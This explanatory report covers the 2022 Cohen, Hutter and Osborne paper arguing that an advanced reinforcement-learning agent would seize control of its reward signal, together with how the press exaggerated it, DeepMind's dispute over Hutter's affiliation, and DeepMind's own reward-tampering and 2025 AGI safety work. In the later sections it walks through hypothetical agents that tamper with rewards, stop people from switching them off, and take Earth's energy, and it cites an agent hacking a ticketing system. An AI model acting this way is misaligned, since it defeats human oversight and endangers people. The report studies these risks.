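# The 2022 headline that Oxford and DeepMind researchers say AI will "likely annihilate humanity"

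## The paper and the news coverage of September 2022

In September 2022, several news sites reported that researchers at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had concluded that artificial intelligence (AI) would probably wipe out humanity. The reports were based on a peer-reviewed paper whose three authors do argue that a catastrophe is likely, but only for one kind of AI, far more capable than any that existed in 2022, and only if several assumptions hold. DeepMind denied any involvement.

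### The authors and their subject

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* on 29 August 2022 in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Cohen, the lead author, was then a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford. He worked with Osborne, a professor of machine learning there, whom Exeter College, Osborne's Oxford college, lists as Maike Osborne. Hutter's website described him as a senior researcher at DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University in Canberra, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*.

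The paper is a twelve-page theoretical argument. One reader on the technology forum Slashdot skimmed it and counted one equation, three lines of pseudocode (program steps written for people to read) and no supporting code or simulations.

The paper is about reinforcement learning (RL) agents that plan in an environment they do not know beforehand. In this field, an agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. An RL agent also receives a reward, a number that carries information about how well it is doing, and is trained or designed to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. In an article for The Conversation, a site where academics explain their research, Cohen and Hutter credited RL with programs that beat people at chess and Go and with new designs for fusion reactors. Cohen qualified this in an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael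 Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, saying that programmers give a chess or Go program the rules in advance, whereas an RL agent in the full sense, like those in the paper, has to learn what its actions do.

The University of Oxford's news item about the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, compares an RL agent to a dog that works out which actions lead to a treat and then performs them. Cohen later extended the comparison in evidence to the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, published in the transcript *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said that a dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself and no longer needs to do tricks, and that a bear in the woods would probably take the bag of treats from a person who tried to train it.

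The bear stands for the danger described in the paper. A very capable agent might take control of the physical process that delivers its reward, instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. This report calls that reward intervention; other writers call it wireheading or reward tampering. The agent could then always use more energy to protect its supply of reward, including energy that people need to grow food. The argument that the first of these steps leads to the last depends on six assumptions.

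Cohen and colleagues write in the abstract that, "given a few assumptions", the agent will meet "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal", which will lead it to intervene. The abstract does not contain the words "catastrophe", "extinction" or "humanity", and its last sentence introduces a review of approaches that may avoid the problem. The body of the paper is blunter, and reporters found in it the sentence "Losing this game would be fatal", which refers to a contest for energy between people and the agent.

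### From a Twitter thread to the headlines

The story reached the press through Twitter, where Cohen posted a thread of fifteen messages about the paper on 6 September. In the first, which Greek Reporter (2022) reproduced, Cohen named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who had already argued that advanced AI threatens humanity. Cohen wrote that the new paper reached the same conclusion while noting "a few (very plausible) assumptions on which such arguments depend". Nearly every outlet went on to use a line from the third message. Cohen began that message with "Under the conditions we have identified", described the paper's conclusion as much stronger than that of any earlier publication, and ended with "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably serious, permanent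 loss of humanity's prospects.

Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, interviewed Cohen and ran the first widely read article. It was out by 14 September, when Slashdot carried long extracts. Other outlets followed, and these were their headlines:

- Motherboard, by 14 September: *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*
- IFLScience, in an article by James Felton (2022), 14 September: *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*
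- Business Today, in an article by Basudha Das (2022), 16 September: *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*
- BGR (2022), last updated on 19 September: *New paper by Google and Oxford scientists claims AI will soon destroy mankind*
- Futurism, in an article by Victor Tangermann: *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*
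- The Independent: *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*
- BroBible, an entertainment site: *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity*

No outlet appears to have printed the exact words "likely annihilate humanity". Futurism and BroBible came closest, and the phrase looks like a blend of their wordings. Motherboard's reporter used "annihilate humanity", but in a sceptical passage that compared the fear of a murderous artificial mind to the fear of alien invaders.

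Tangermann, Greek Reporter and BroBible all reused Cohen's interview with Motherboard, so the seven headlines did not come from seven independent readings of the paper. Some writers also attributed the Motherboard reporter's own remarks to the scientists. The reporter had commented that people should be moving towards more powerful AI slowly, "if at all". The Independent printed that sentence as a quotation from Cohen and presented it under the headline as a warning from the paper. In Business Today, Das likewise turned the reporter's comparison with aliens into a concern that the paper had "highlighted". Felton's article was the best of the group. He described the paper's central thought experiment, quoted the text at length, and made clear that the scenario is set in a time when AI could beat people at any game as easily as people beat chimpanzees.

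### How the wording changed

Cohen's sentence began with a condition that all the headlines left out. Felton's subheading left it out too, quoting the sentence only from "Our conclusion" onwards. Tangermann quoted the whole sentence, but the article mentioned the assumptions only once more, in a last paragraph that began "If these assumptions hold true", without having named any of them.

The missing condition changes the size of the claim. Write A for the case in which somebody builds an agent of the kind the paper describes and all its assumptions hold. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

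P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A).

The paper is about P(catastrophe | A), the chance of catastrophe given A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 90% and that A has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that A is true and catastrophe follows is then 45%. Estimating the total chance of catastrophe also requires estimating how likely A is and what other dangers remain if A is false.

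Cohen made such an estimate in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which he wrote for a prize competition. He assumed that human-level AI arrives by 2070 and added up the probabilities of the ways humanity might survive it, choosing figures that favoured survival. They came to 61%, which left at least 39% for catastrophe. He assigned up to 48% to the possibility that governments or other groups stop anyone from deploying the dangerous kind of agent, and only 10% to the possibility that the paper's assumptions reliably fail in practice. Because he chose figures that favoured survival, his real estimate of the risk may have been well above 39%. Still, the paper's lead author set out to defend an overall risk of "more than 35%", which is a weaker claim than "AI will likely annihilate humankind".

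The headline writers also wrote "AI" where the authors had written about a sufficiently advanced RL agent, which is a much narrower category. Cohen told the MPs that programs which only make predictions, or which imitate people, should not be expected to behave this way. In the essay he wrote that he did not expect merely human-level AI to present an existential risk, except by helping to create something more advanced.

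The body of Motherboard's article blurred the same distinction. The reporter introduced the paper by describing generative adversarial networks (GANs) and called them the most successful AI models of the day. A GAN has two parts: one generates something, such as a picture, and the other grades it. GANs are not the paper's subject, and a GAN is not an agent that plans its actions in the world over a long period, though the grading may look like a reward. On Hear This Idea, Cohen classed image generation as unsupervised learning, in which software models a collection of data, and called reinforcement learning "entirely different". Das took the mistake further and wrote that GANs might themselves one day adopt harmful "cheating strategies".

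BGR added "soon" in its headline, but its article had AI rising up "one day". Oxford's news item described the research as about "AI that does not yet exist" and referred to "plenty of time" before such agents become a reality.

News coverage both strengthened and weakened the prediction. Motherboard and BGR wrote "will". BGR's article also changed Cohen's "likely" to "very likely", and Das did the same, although the Business Today headline softened the claim to "might".

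The coverage departed further from the paper on what anyone could do about the danger. Tangermann wrote that, according to the researchers, there is "not a whole lot we can do about it", and Greek Reporter repeated the sentence. The Independent's headline included the words "likely unavoidable". The authors had written nearly the opposite. Their abstract ends with possible ways to avoid the problem, and in The Conversation Cohen and Hutter asked engineers to design agents for which the paper's assumptions don't hold, and policymakers to consider laws against building dangerous agents. One law they suggested would ban agents that use a lot of computing power to make long-range plans in settings where people are present.

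One of the three authors worked at DeepMind, and the paper listed both DeepMind and an Australian university as his affiliations. Motherboard's headline correctly referred to one researcher. Futurism and BroBible instead wrote "researchers at Google Deepmind", and coverage elsewhere said "Google scientists". Both phrases suggested that the company endorsed the result.

### What the reporters had to go on

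The alarm in the press coverage had a basis in Cohen and Hutter's public statements. In a public thread, Cohen used the words "not just possible, but likely" and called the assumptions "very plausible". Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Cohen wrote that tampering of this kind "would likely lead to the extinction of biological life", a stronger claim than any in the headlines. A reporter who summarized these statements as "scientists say AI will probably kill us" would have left out the conditions but conveyed the researchers' alarm accurately.

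Motherboard's article was also more careful than its headline. The reporter wrote that the prediction rested on many assumptions and that the paper called nearly all of them "contestable or conceivably avoidable". That phrase is in slight tension with Cohen's "very plausible", but an author can believe an assumption and still accept that others may dispute it or that engineers may find a way to make it false.

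The same article gave much of its space to a critic, Khadijah Abdurahman, director of We Be Imagining at Columbia University, who had written about algorithms in the American child welfare system. According to Abdurahman, they are used to justify more surveillance of Black and brown families. Abdurahman was not worried about extinction by a superintelligent machine ("that seems like a fear of God") and wanted attention on systems that already decide what happens to people. Abdurahman said that classification by these systems itself moves people around and shapes which families can exist, so the problem goes beyond inaccuracy or bias. Motherboard's reporter concluded that focusing on extinction could lead people to overlook those whom algorithms are harming now.

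This is a serious point about where attention should go, but it doesn't affect the paper's reasoning, because an argument about future agents can be sound even if existing systems do more harm today. Cohen partly conceded the point in the interview. He said one lesson of such arguments might be more suspicion of the agents that people already deploy, and he thought one could "get there without the work in this paper".

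Other reactions were dismissive. Some Slashdot readers suspected a bid for research funding. In *Oh, Not This Again* at Mind Matters, Denyse O'Leary quoted BGR's text and a headline of 20 September, *AI likely to WIPE OUT humanity, Oxford and Google researchers warn*, and objected that nobody had explained how a program doing calculations becomes a being with wants and ambitions. The objection fits the news stories, in which machines "rise up", better than it fits the paper. Cohen and colleagues start from an agent that people have built to maximise reward and ask what it would do if it were very good at that, so their argument does not require an agent that acquires ambitions of its own.

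When Cohen and Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons committee on 25 January 2023, Cohen said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He also told the MPs that the risks come "only from a specific subclass of algorithms". The next day, TRT World (2023) ran the headline *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'*, which kept the "could" but again referred to AI in general.

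## What DeepMind said about Marcus Hutter's affiliation

*AI Magazine* listed Marcus Hutter's posts at both DeepMind and the Australian National University (ANU). After Motherboard published its article, DeepMind objected to the listing and asked Motherboard to remove the company's name from the story.

### The statement and the requests for correction

A DeepMind spokesperson wrote to Motherboard that the company "was not involved in this work" and that the authors had asked for corrections. DeepMind called the listing of Hutter's affiliation an "error" and said he had contributed only as a member of his university. It added that its staff hold a wide range of views, and that many are also professors who do academic research separately from their jobs at the company. Motherboard added the statement to its article as an update, then published a second article about the dispute.

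Vice reported in that second article that Cohen had asked Motherboard for a similar correction. Motherboard kept its headline because its policy is to correct headlines only for factual errors. The headline was accurate on the disputed point, since a DeepMind researcher had co-authored the paper. Its real fault was the word "will", which dropped Cohen's conditions, but neither request, as Vice described them, concerned that word.

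DeepMind and Motherboard could both be right. An affiliation on a scientific paper usually shows which institution supported the work, and an author may also have another employer that was not involved. The journal could therefore have been wrong to list DeepMind as Hutter's affiliation even though he worked there.

DeepMind denied taking part in the research but did not criticise the argument or reject the conclusions, and it declined to tell Motherboard whether it agreed with them. The spokesperson said only that DeepMind works to guard against harmful uses of AI and thinks "deeply" about safety and ethics. It would therefore have been wrong to report either that DeepMind had announced the findings or that it had disowned them.

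From the start, Felton's article for IFLScience correctly described the paper as "co-authored by a senior scientist" at DeepMind. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, credited scientists from Oxford and DeepMind at the top of its article but reported DeepMind's denial further down.

DeepMind told Motherboard that the journal was removing the affiliation. The affiliation was still there when Motherboard published its second article, and it is unclear whether *AI Magazine* ever removed it.

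### Did the company distance itself from awkward research?

Motherboard's reporter was skeptical of DeepMind's explanation and argued that Google uses the blurred line between company and university research to deflect criticism when that suits it. The reporter's main evidence was the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of program that now runs chatbots.

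According to Vice, Google approved Gebru's paper internally, then demanded that she withdraw it and take her name off it, and finally fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although the company's review takes two weeks, and that reviewers found it ignored too much relevant research. According to Dean, Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google refused them and accepted her decision to resign. Gebru has always maintained that she did not resign.

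Gebru saw a link with Hutter's case. After Motherboard's first article, she tweeted that she had once asked Google if she could put her name on the paper with a different affiliation, and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru and whom Google fired in February 2021, tweeted that Google had claimed full control over what they published as employees. If both recollections are accurate, Google refused Gebru the kind of separation between research and employer that DeepMind later cited to explain Hutter's role.

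But the cases differ in other ways. Gebru worked for Google's own research division, which was separate from DeepMind until Google merged part of it with DeepMind in 2023. Hutter already held a university post that the work could be part of. Google wanted Gebru's paper withdrawn, or at least its employees' names removed, whereas DeepMind asked for its own name to be removed. Vice reported no attempt to stop Hutter from publishing or to have the paper retracted.

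The timing fits either explanation. The paper had been public for about two weeks, with DeepMind's name on it, when Motherboard's article appeared. DeepMind may have learned of a mistake only when reporters pointed it out, or it may have tolerated the listing until the headlines became embarrassing. Cohen's request for a correction supports DeepMind's version, since he was a doctoral student at Oxford, but he may also have wanted to spare a co-author trouble at work. Records showing whether Hutter worked on the paper on DeepMind's time, or whether DeepMind reviewed it before publication, would settle the matter, but DeepMind's statement included no such records.

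The question of what DeepMind's researchers may say in public came up again in November 2026, when Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported for Futurism that employees in London were increasingly frustrated with legal restrictions on their speech. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) described these as contract clauses that restrict criticism for life. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new staff, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too. Such clauses might explain why a researcher keeps quiet, but they are not evidence about whether Hutter did a particular piece of work in 2022 for DeepMind or for ANU.

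### Research on reward tampering under DeepMind's name

The paper's subject was already familiar at DeepMind. In 2019, Hutter and Tom Everitt released the first version of a long paper on reward tampering. Two more authors joined them for the revised version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which lists DeepMind as an affiliation for all four. Hutter appears under both DeepMind and ANU, with a Google email address. An author used to giving both affiliations could easily have done so again in 2022 out of habit, which would fit DeepMind's description of the listing as an error. The acknowledgements include a Michael Cohen, presumably the one who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

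Everitt and colleagues open by asking whether people can get an RL agent of any ability to do what they want, or whether a sufficiently capable one will always find a shortcut to its reward. To study this they separate two quantities. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent, and the intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward system worked as its designers meant it to:

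observed reward: R<sub>t</sub> = R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>)

intended reward: R*<sub>t</sub> = R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ*)

S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time t, Θ<sub>t</sub> is the rule for calculating reward actually in use at that time, and Θ* is the rule the designers intended. An agent can raise its observed reward by improving the state of the world, which is what people want, or by changing Θ<sub>t</sub>.

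In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the area contains two rocks and no diamonds, so the intended reward is −2. If the agent rewrites the reward program to add rocks instead of subtracting them, the observed reward becomes +2, though the agent has done nothing useful. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. They distinguish it from tampering with the program's input, for example by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera that checks the goal area.

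The authors thought that RL agents would often have an instrumental goal to tamper, as a means of getting more reward, but that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to do it seriously. One possible exception was social media algorithms, which, on Stuart Russell's hypothesis, influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If they do, and if their intended task is to serve useful content, then existing software already tampers with its reward. Asked whether a future system could find such opportunities, the authors answered "In principle, yes", reasoning that people can plainly see how these tricks produce reward.

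A paper under DeepMind's name had already treated the central worry of the 2022 paper as a real engineering problem. It did not go as far as the 2022 paper, partly because of its method. Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows show what can cause what. If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions through some feature of the world to its reward, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing that feature. If there is such a chain, the agent may or may not gain by it, so, as they note, a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. The method suits their aim of finding designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. It cannot support a forecast that tampering is likely, let alone that it would kill everyone.

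### The 2025 safety paper and "permanently destroy humanity"

In April 2025 DeepMind published a long paper of its own on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. All thirty authors had worked on it at DeepMind. They included the company's co-founder Shane Legg, as well as Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, who had written about reward tampering with Hutter, but not Hutter himself.

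Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reported in Fortune that, according to DeepMind, human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". The quoted words come from the DeepMind paper's definition of severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and they decline to set an exact threshold. They say that a fatal crash of a self-driving car does not count, because ordinary cars crash regularly, while existential risks "that permanently destroy humanity" clearly do. They leave it to society to judge everything in between.

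Two sentences later, Shah and colleagues make their own claim about AGI, which they expect "could pose potential risk of severe harm". This warning covers everything on the severe part of the scale, and they attach no probability to it. Further down, Nolan quoted the passage at length, including that sentence, but left out the car crash, so readers saw only the catastrophic end of the scale. Shah and colleagues also call themselves "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will arrive and find it "plausible" that it will by 2030, but Fortune's headline presented this as a prediction.

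Nolan was careful in other respects. She told readers that the authors had not explained how AGI might cause extinction, and that most of the paper is about preventing severe harm. She also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who called the effort admirable but said that "much more is needed", and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who considered AGI too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation.

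DeepMind's announcement was milder than either the paper or the news story. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented", and did not use the words "existential" or "extinction". They illustrated misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that people did not intend, with a program that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats already taken.

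The full paper gives more serious reasons for precaution. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can release most technologies in stages, watch for problems and fix them, but cannot do this when a harm is so large that even one occurrence would be unacceptable. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by calculation before any test. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose training the system to pursue the intended goal and, in case the training fails, treating it as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

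Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed a public statement in 2023 calling for action to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Fortune (2026) reported her view that the odds of extinction are not zero, which is compatible with almost any estimate, including one far below Cohen's.

Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and expect their methods to work for systems moderately more capable than the people overseeing them. They leave the new risks of superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, to future research. Cohen's argument in the 2022 paper concerns agents well beyond human level, so Shah and colleagues neither adopt his conclusion nor respond to it in what is DeepMind's main public account of severe harm.

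## How the argument gets from reward to human extinction

The first four of the 2022 paper's six assumptions are meant to show that an advanced RL agent would try to control the signal that delivers its reward, and the last two that it would succeed.

### The magic box

Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in The Conversation using the paper's thought experiment. Suppose people have a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is as good as it could be. They want an AI to improve the world, so they point a camera at the box. A program reads the number from the image and passes it to an RL agent as its reward. The agent then learns which actions make the number go up.

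The imaginary box is meant to set aside a familiar problem, that designers often reward the wrong thing. Cohen gave Hear This Idea a well-known example, a program that collected bonus items in a boat-racing game instead of racing. Such examples can suggest that more careful designers would have avoided the problem. The magic box measures exactly what people care about, so if an agent that relies on it still goes wrong, a badly chosen measure can't be the reason.

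The interviewer asked why people couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that the agent would then have its actions, its observations and a string of text, and that he had seen no convincing way to turn these into a program that does what the text means, though he did not rule one out. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but Cohen pointed out that ChatGPT's developers had trained it partly with rewards, which raises the same question of where the reward comes from. In his view, people have to inform an agent about its goal through some physical process, such as a camera or an internet feed of economic data, and the agent might interfere with that process.

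### Two explanations for the same rewards

The agent has to learn how its actions lead to reward, and researchers call a hypothesis about this a world-model. Two of them matter here:

- **The distal model:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **The proximal model:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computer, and "proximal" means close to it. Cohen borrowed the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content, which is to explain why a perception counts as being of a tree rather than of the light that travels from the tree to the eye. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera, but two models are enough to show the problem.

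Both models fit everything the agent has seen. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have been the same at every step. When the box showed 0.6, the camera saw 0.6 and the agent received 0.6. More data of the same kind would not help, as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, makes clear. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, built an agent around the rule, which in simplified form is:

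P(model | data) = P(model) × P(data | model) / P(data)

P(model), the prior, is the probability the agent gives the model before seeing the data. P(data | model) is the probability the model gave to what the agent saw. If the distal and proximal models predicted the past equally well, the data cannot change the ratio between their probabilities. An agent that started with 0.9 for the distal model and 0.1 for the proximal model, and considered no others, would still have the same probabilities after a million readings.

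In one version of their abstract, Cohen and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate "the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is the state of the world that people meant it to describe. They add that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself what people wanted. Every reward the agent observes has come through its sensor, so an observation can show that the distal model is wrong and the proximal model is right, but never the reverse.

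The 2021 paper contained an earlier form of the argument, about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an RL agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent, and it would take far too much computing power to build. One of those hypotheses is that reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Since that is true, AIXI would probably come to believe it, and would then take over the world to control the key if it could. AIXI considers this dangerous hypothesis by definition, but for agents that somebody might actually build, one has to assume that they would consider it.

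### The six assumptions

Cohen went through the assumptions in order on Hear This Idea:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its goal at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes understanding the value of information.
3. Its prior does not heavily favour the distal model over the proximal model.
4. Testing which model is right costs little.
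5. With a rich enough set of available actions, it is probably possible for the agent to take control.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends assumption 1 by arguing that an agent must form good hypotheses to do difficult tasks well. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each, must use the early attempts to work out what earns points. The 2022 paper has a different example, which Cohen quotes in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. An agent talking to a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at forming hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it. People can think of the proximal model, so an agent this capable should think of it too. Cohen called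 this the team's "key insight" in the University of Oxford's news item. Other researchers dispute whether a trained agent would aim at reward.

Assumption 2 is that the agent will try to find something out when the benefits of knowing it outweigh the drawbacks of finding out. Cohen warned that this need not be true of every advanced agent, since he had deliberately designed one that violates the assumption. But he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy it, because it is hard to act very competently without choosing sensibly what to learn.

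Assumption 3 requires only that the agent give the proximal model enough weight to be worth checking, even if it finds the distal model more likely. Cohen reasons that an agent doing useful work in the real world must already understand things like computers and cameras, so it has to represent little more to consider that its reward comes from a camera. In the essay, he compares dismissing the proximal model without evidence to human dogmatism. An agent that dismissed one reasonable hypothesis this way would probably dismiss others, and would be less competent as a result.

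### Why a chess program is different

Assumption 3 can fail, and Cohen's example is a program that has only ever played chess. In its distal model, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. Its proximal model has to include planet Earth, a computer on it that is simulating a chess game, and a memory cell that records who won. The proximal model is so much longer that a program biased toward simple explanations would give it almost no weight. The program would act on the distal model and go on playing chess. The argument would not show that it was dangerous, however strong it became at chess.

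The program would also have difficulty running a test, because it can only move pieces and would have to choose pawn moves that somehow influenced the people watching.

Cohen says in the essay that the same may apply to other programs that work in small artificial worlds, such as AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Such programs can be valuable, but Cohen doubts that people will build only AI of this kind. At present a person has to notice that a real problem can be turned into a small, self-contained puzzle. A very advanced agent could do that better than its designers, and Cohen thinks they would then have little reason to give it a puzzle instead of the real problem. He also expects developers to give many agents a ready-made model of the real world, much as they now build on models that others have trained.

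These predictions about what developers will find useful are less certain than the point about chess. They matter because assumption 3 depends on both how intelligent an agent is and what work people give it.

### When a test is worth its cost

In the magic box example, the agent can test the two models by putting a slip of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Cohen thinks assumption 4 is very likely to hold, because a brilliant agent with many possible actions can usually find an experiment that gives up little reward. To show that the test must give up a lot of reward, someone would have to rule out a better experiment among all those actions, which is hard to do.

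How cheap the test has to be depends on the agent's prior and on how far ahead it plans. The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and will go on showing 0.6. The test costs the agent 1 unit of reward. If the proximal model is right, control of the camera would raise the reward from 0.6 to 1 at every later step, a gain of 0.4. The expected gain from testing is then:

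prior of the proximal model × 0.4 × number of steps that count

The agent should run the test if the result is greater than 1.

| Prior of the proximal model | Steps that count | Expected gain | Does the agent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | No |
| One in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | No |

In the first case, the agent rates the proximal model as probably wrong but still has an overwhelming reason to check. In the second, the agent is myopic, meaning it counts only near-term rewards. The third case resembles the chess program. Cohen's example of an agent that shouldn't run a test combines the second and third cases. That agent assigns one hypothesis a billion times the probability of the other and counts only the next five rewards.

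The formula also shows that assumption 3 has no fixed threshold. The further ahead an agent plans, the more strongly its prior has to favour the distal model before it can safely ignore the alternative. Over a million steps, any prior for the alternative above one in 400,000 justifies the test. Over more than 2.5 billion steps, a prior of one in a billion would be enough.

Suppose the agent runs the test by holding a slip of paper that reads 1 in front of a box that reads 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera sees the slip, and the reward is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the distal model's probability by zero, because that model gave a reward of 1 zero probability. If these are the only two models, the proximal model's probability rises from 0.1 to 1 in one step. From then on, the best plan the agent can find is one that controls what the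 camera sees.

Cohen later noticed that the argument also needs the test to be possible, a condition the paper had not listed separately. He treats an impossible test as an infinitely expensive one, so it falls under assumption 4. For example, an agent that no longer received any reward signal could never find out which model was right. Cohen thinks it would pursue both goals at once, guarding a slip reading 1 in front of the camera and also putting vast resources into raising the number on the box, which by definition means improving the world. The harm in the main argument therefore depends on the agent learning that it can ignore the box.

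### From control of the camera to extinction

The danger comes from what the agent would do to keep a slip of paper in front of a camera. People who saw the slip would remove it or switch the agent off, and the reward would stop. An interviewer suggested that the agent might choose an easier trick, such as changing the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen answered that the agent would still have to stop people from interfering with the computer.

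Cohen and Hutter list asteroids and cosmic rays alongside "meddling humans" as things that could go wrong for the agent. It could use more energy to guard against each of them, and its defences would never be perfect. In Cohen's example, an agent can raise the probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, which reduces the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. A person would probably not think that worth an enormous effort, but the agent would make it, because it ranks plans by expected reward alone and the safer plan has slightly more. People are reluctant to use energy, but Cohen said it is unclear how to build that reluctance into an agent.

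People need energy too, above all to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would be competing with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth. If the agent won, there would be none left for people to live on. Even if the agent hated no one, people would die because they use energy that could go into protecting the camera, or because they might interfere with it.

This last step needs assumptions 5 and 6. Under assumption 5, an agent with enough different actions available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The chess program's moves are too limited for that, but an agent that can send messages or run software has far more options. Under assumption 6, the agent would win the contest for energy because people would be the weaker player. Cohen said this seemed "pretty clear" to him.

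Cohen thinks people could not rely on other AI systems to defend them, because similar agents would have the same reason to seize control of their own rewards. Two equally powerful agents would also have little to fight about. For example, a system for deflecting comets would protect both of their cameras, so they could share it and leave people out. This argument applies only if the defending systems are themselves long-term planners that satisfy the first four assumptions.

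The interviewers also asked whether the two models mattered, since any agent might fear interruption and seek power. Cohen said they do. An agent convinced of the distal model might still gather power, but it would use it to raise the number on the box, and so make the world better. In another version of the example, the reward is a person's report of how satisfied they are. An agent convinced that it had to satisfy that person might avoid taking over the world, because the person might not like it. The catastrophe requires both a goal that differs from what people wanted and enough power to pursue it against their will.

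The weakest part of the energy argument may be the word "always". Cohen said that once an agent is almost certain of its reward, unfamiliar actions become less attractive because they might go wrong. He was explaining why the agent would not tamper with its own computer, but the point also applies to building more defences. At some stage, the risk of adding another layer could outweigh the extra safety. However, people might run out of energy before the agent reached that stage.

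### What counts as "sufficiently advanced"

In the essay, Cohen explains that "sufficiently advanced" means capable enough to take over the world if the agent wanted to. This definition makes assumptions 5 and 6 easier to accept. Assumption 6 then amounts to little more than the claim that such an agent is a coherent idea, as Cohen acknowledges. The difficult question becomes whether anyone will ever build one.

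The argument also does not scale down smoothly to weaker systems. An interviewer suggested that a somewhat less advanced agent might cause a somewhat smaller disaster. Cohen doubted it, because an agent that people can still switch off would lose reward by doing anything that looked bad. Good behaviour by a weaker agent would therefore be little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues concluded from this that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents, and that developers should not be allowed to build them. They also extended the concern from RL agents to other AI that makes long-term plans.

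The argument is conditional and theoretical, so the magic box is not evidence of how often real systems would behave this way. Cohen said the argument turns people's uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about its assumptions, which they can examine one at a time.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward maximisation and the imitation of humans as the two main ways people could lose control of AI. It says that the harm could extend to human extinction, but that opinions differ on how likely this is.

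The argument does not include a date either. Cohen told Hear This Idea that agents this advanced might plausibly take another 80 years, though he did not think that particularly likely. When a member of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked him about superhuman AI in January 2023, he said he had "no idea when it will come".

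## Objections, ways out and later evidence

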